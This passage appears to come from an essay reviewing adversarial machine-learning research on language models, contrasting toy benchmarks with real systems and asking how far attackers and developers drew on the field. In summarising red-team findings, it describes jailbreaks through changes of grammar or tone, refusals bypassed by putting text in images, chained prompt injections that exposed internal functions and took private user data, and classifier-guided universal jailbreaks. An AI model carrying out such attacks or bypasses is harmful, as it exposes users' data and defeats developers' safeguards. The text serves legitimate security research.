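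The last objection is that the new problems only look harder because researchers have stopped simplifying them. Researchers could define a toy problem for language models too, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but most have chosen to study real attackers instead. Rando and colleagues present this view fairly, and it does weaken the comparison, because we can't infer a trend by comparing slow progress on a toy problem with slow progress on a real one. But it gives no reason to expect quick success, since the real problem isn't any easier just because it has always existed.

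### Small problems or deployed systems?

The two 2025 papers draw similar lessons for research. Schwinn and colleagues want tasks whose answers a simple program can check, such as whether a model can be made to use a slur. They also propose training a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a hidden input. Since that input is known to exist, any failure to extract the key is due to the attack. They recommend open models, fixed versions and public leaderboards, and would give up some realism to get results others can repeat.

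There is good evidence for testing attacks on problems with known solutions. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the text attacks of the time were weak. A direct test on chatbots would have shown only that the attacks failed.

The history of the perturbation bound is evidence that making a problem measurable is not enough, since thousands of papers produced defences that did not carry over. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that people, not automated attacks, discovered that a small change of grammar or tone could get past the safety training of most leading models. A benchmark built around one kind of attack would have missed this.

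In a talk, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack and defend real systems, such as malware detectors and ad blockers, where the attacker may not know the model and can hardly query it. He added that he cared less about whether a defence was robust than whether people learned something new from it. Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for a paper, finding weaknesses in real systems and advancing scientific understanding, and ask researchers to state which one applies to theirs. Demonstrating a dangerous attack can be worthwhile even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely, but a paper that claims to explain robustness needs a problem defined precisely enough to test the explanation.

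This division seems sensible as long as nobody mistakes one kind of result for the other. The image literature went wrong when papers solved a small problem and claimed to have made a system secure.

### What attackers and developers took from the research

Real attackers seem to have made little use of gradients, the field's main tool. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing detector, a program that spots fake sign-in pages. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, covering or stretching a company's logo.

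Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) also found, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, that basic methods often worked as well as gradient attacks, and sometimes better. One model that reads images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the same words appeared in a picture. In another test, the team combined several handwritten injections to find a product's internal functions, run them and take private user data. The team also observed that handwritten jailbreaks spread much more widely on forums than texts found by gradient search.

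*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. This lack of evidence is only moderately informative, since a successful intruder has no reason to reveal the method and the victim may see nothing unusual. Still, the pattern makes sense, because attackers rarely have the parameters of the model they are attacking and have no reason to compute an attack while simpler tricks work. As defences improve, automated search may become worth the trouble, and it need not use gradients. For example, the attack that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's first classifiers used only the flags those classifiers raised.

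Developers also ignored much of the research. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers from the previous six years, while almost 90 per cent of the companies and government bodies in a survey from around that time said they were not equipped to protect their models. One reason, according to Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, is that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is one part of a larger system.

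Carlini put it more strongly in a lecture at Berkeley, where he said GPT-4 would be identical if the whole field had never existed, according to a listener's notes (Vaudano, *The security of LLMs*). Nobody can test that directly, but Carlini was more specific in the abstract of a February 2024 lecture, *Making Adversarial ML Practical* (Carlini, 2024). He wrote that the largest models did not use adversarial training, randomised smoothing, differential privacy, filters for poisoned data, or defences against copying. He blamed this largely on attacks that worked in academic settings but did not seem practical.

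Vaudano's notes also include a test for security work: it matters if an attack makes people who don't care about security change what they do. By that test, the field has had more influence since early 2024. OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of production models. Anthropic put classifiers around its models and now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to make copying harder. Carlini had joined Anthropic by the time he gave the 2026 talk *Black-Hat LLMs*. Most of these changes are to the system around the model. Google's VaultGemma is an exception because differential privacy changes how it is trained, but it has a billion parameters, far fewer than the models Carlini was describing.
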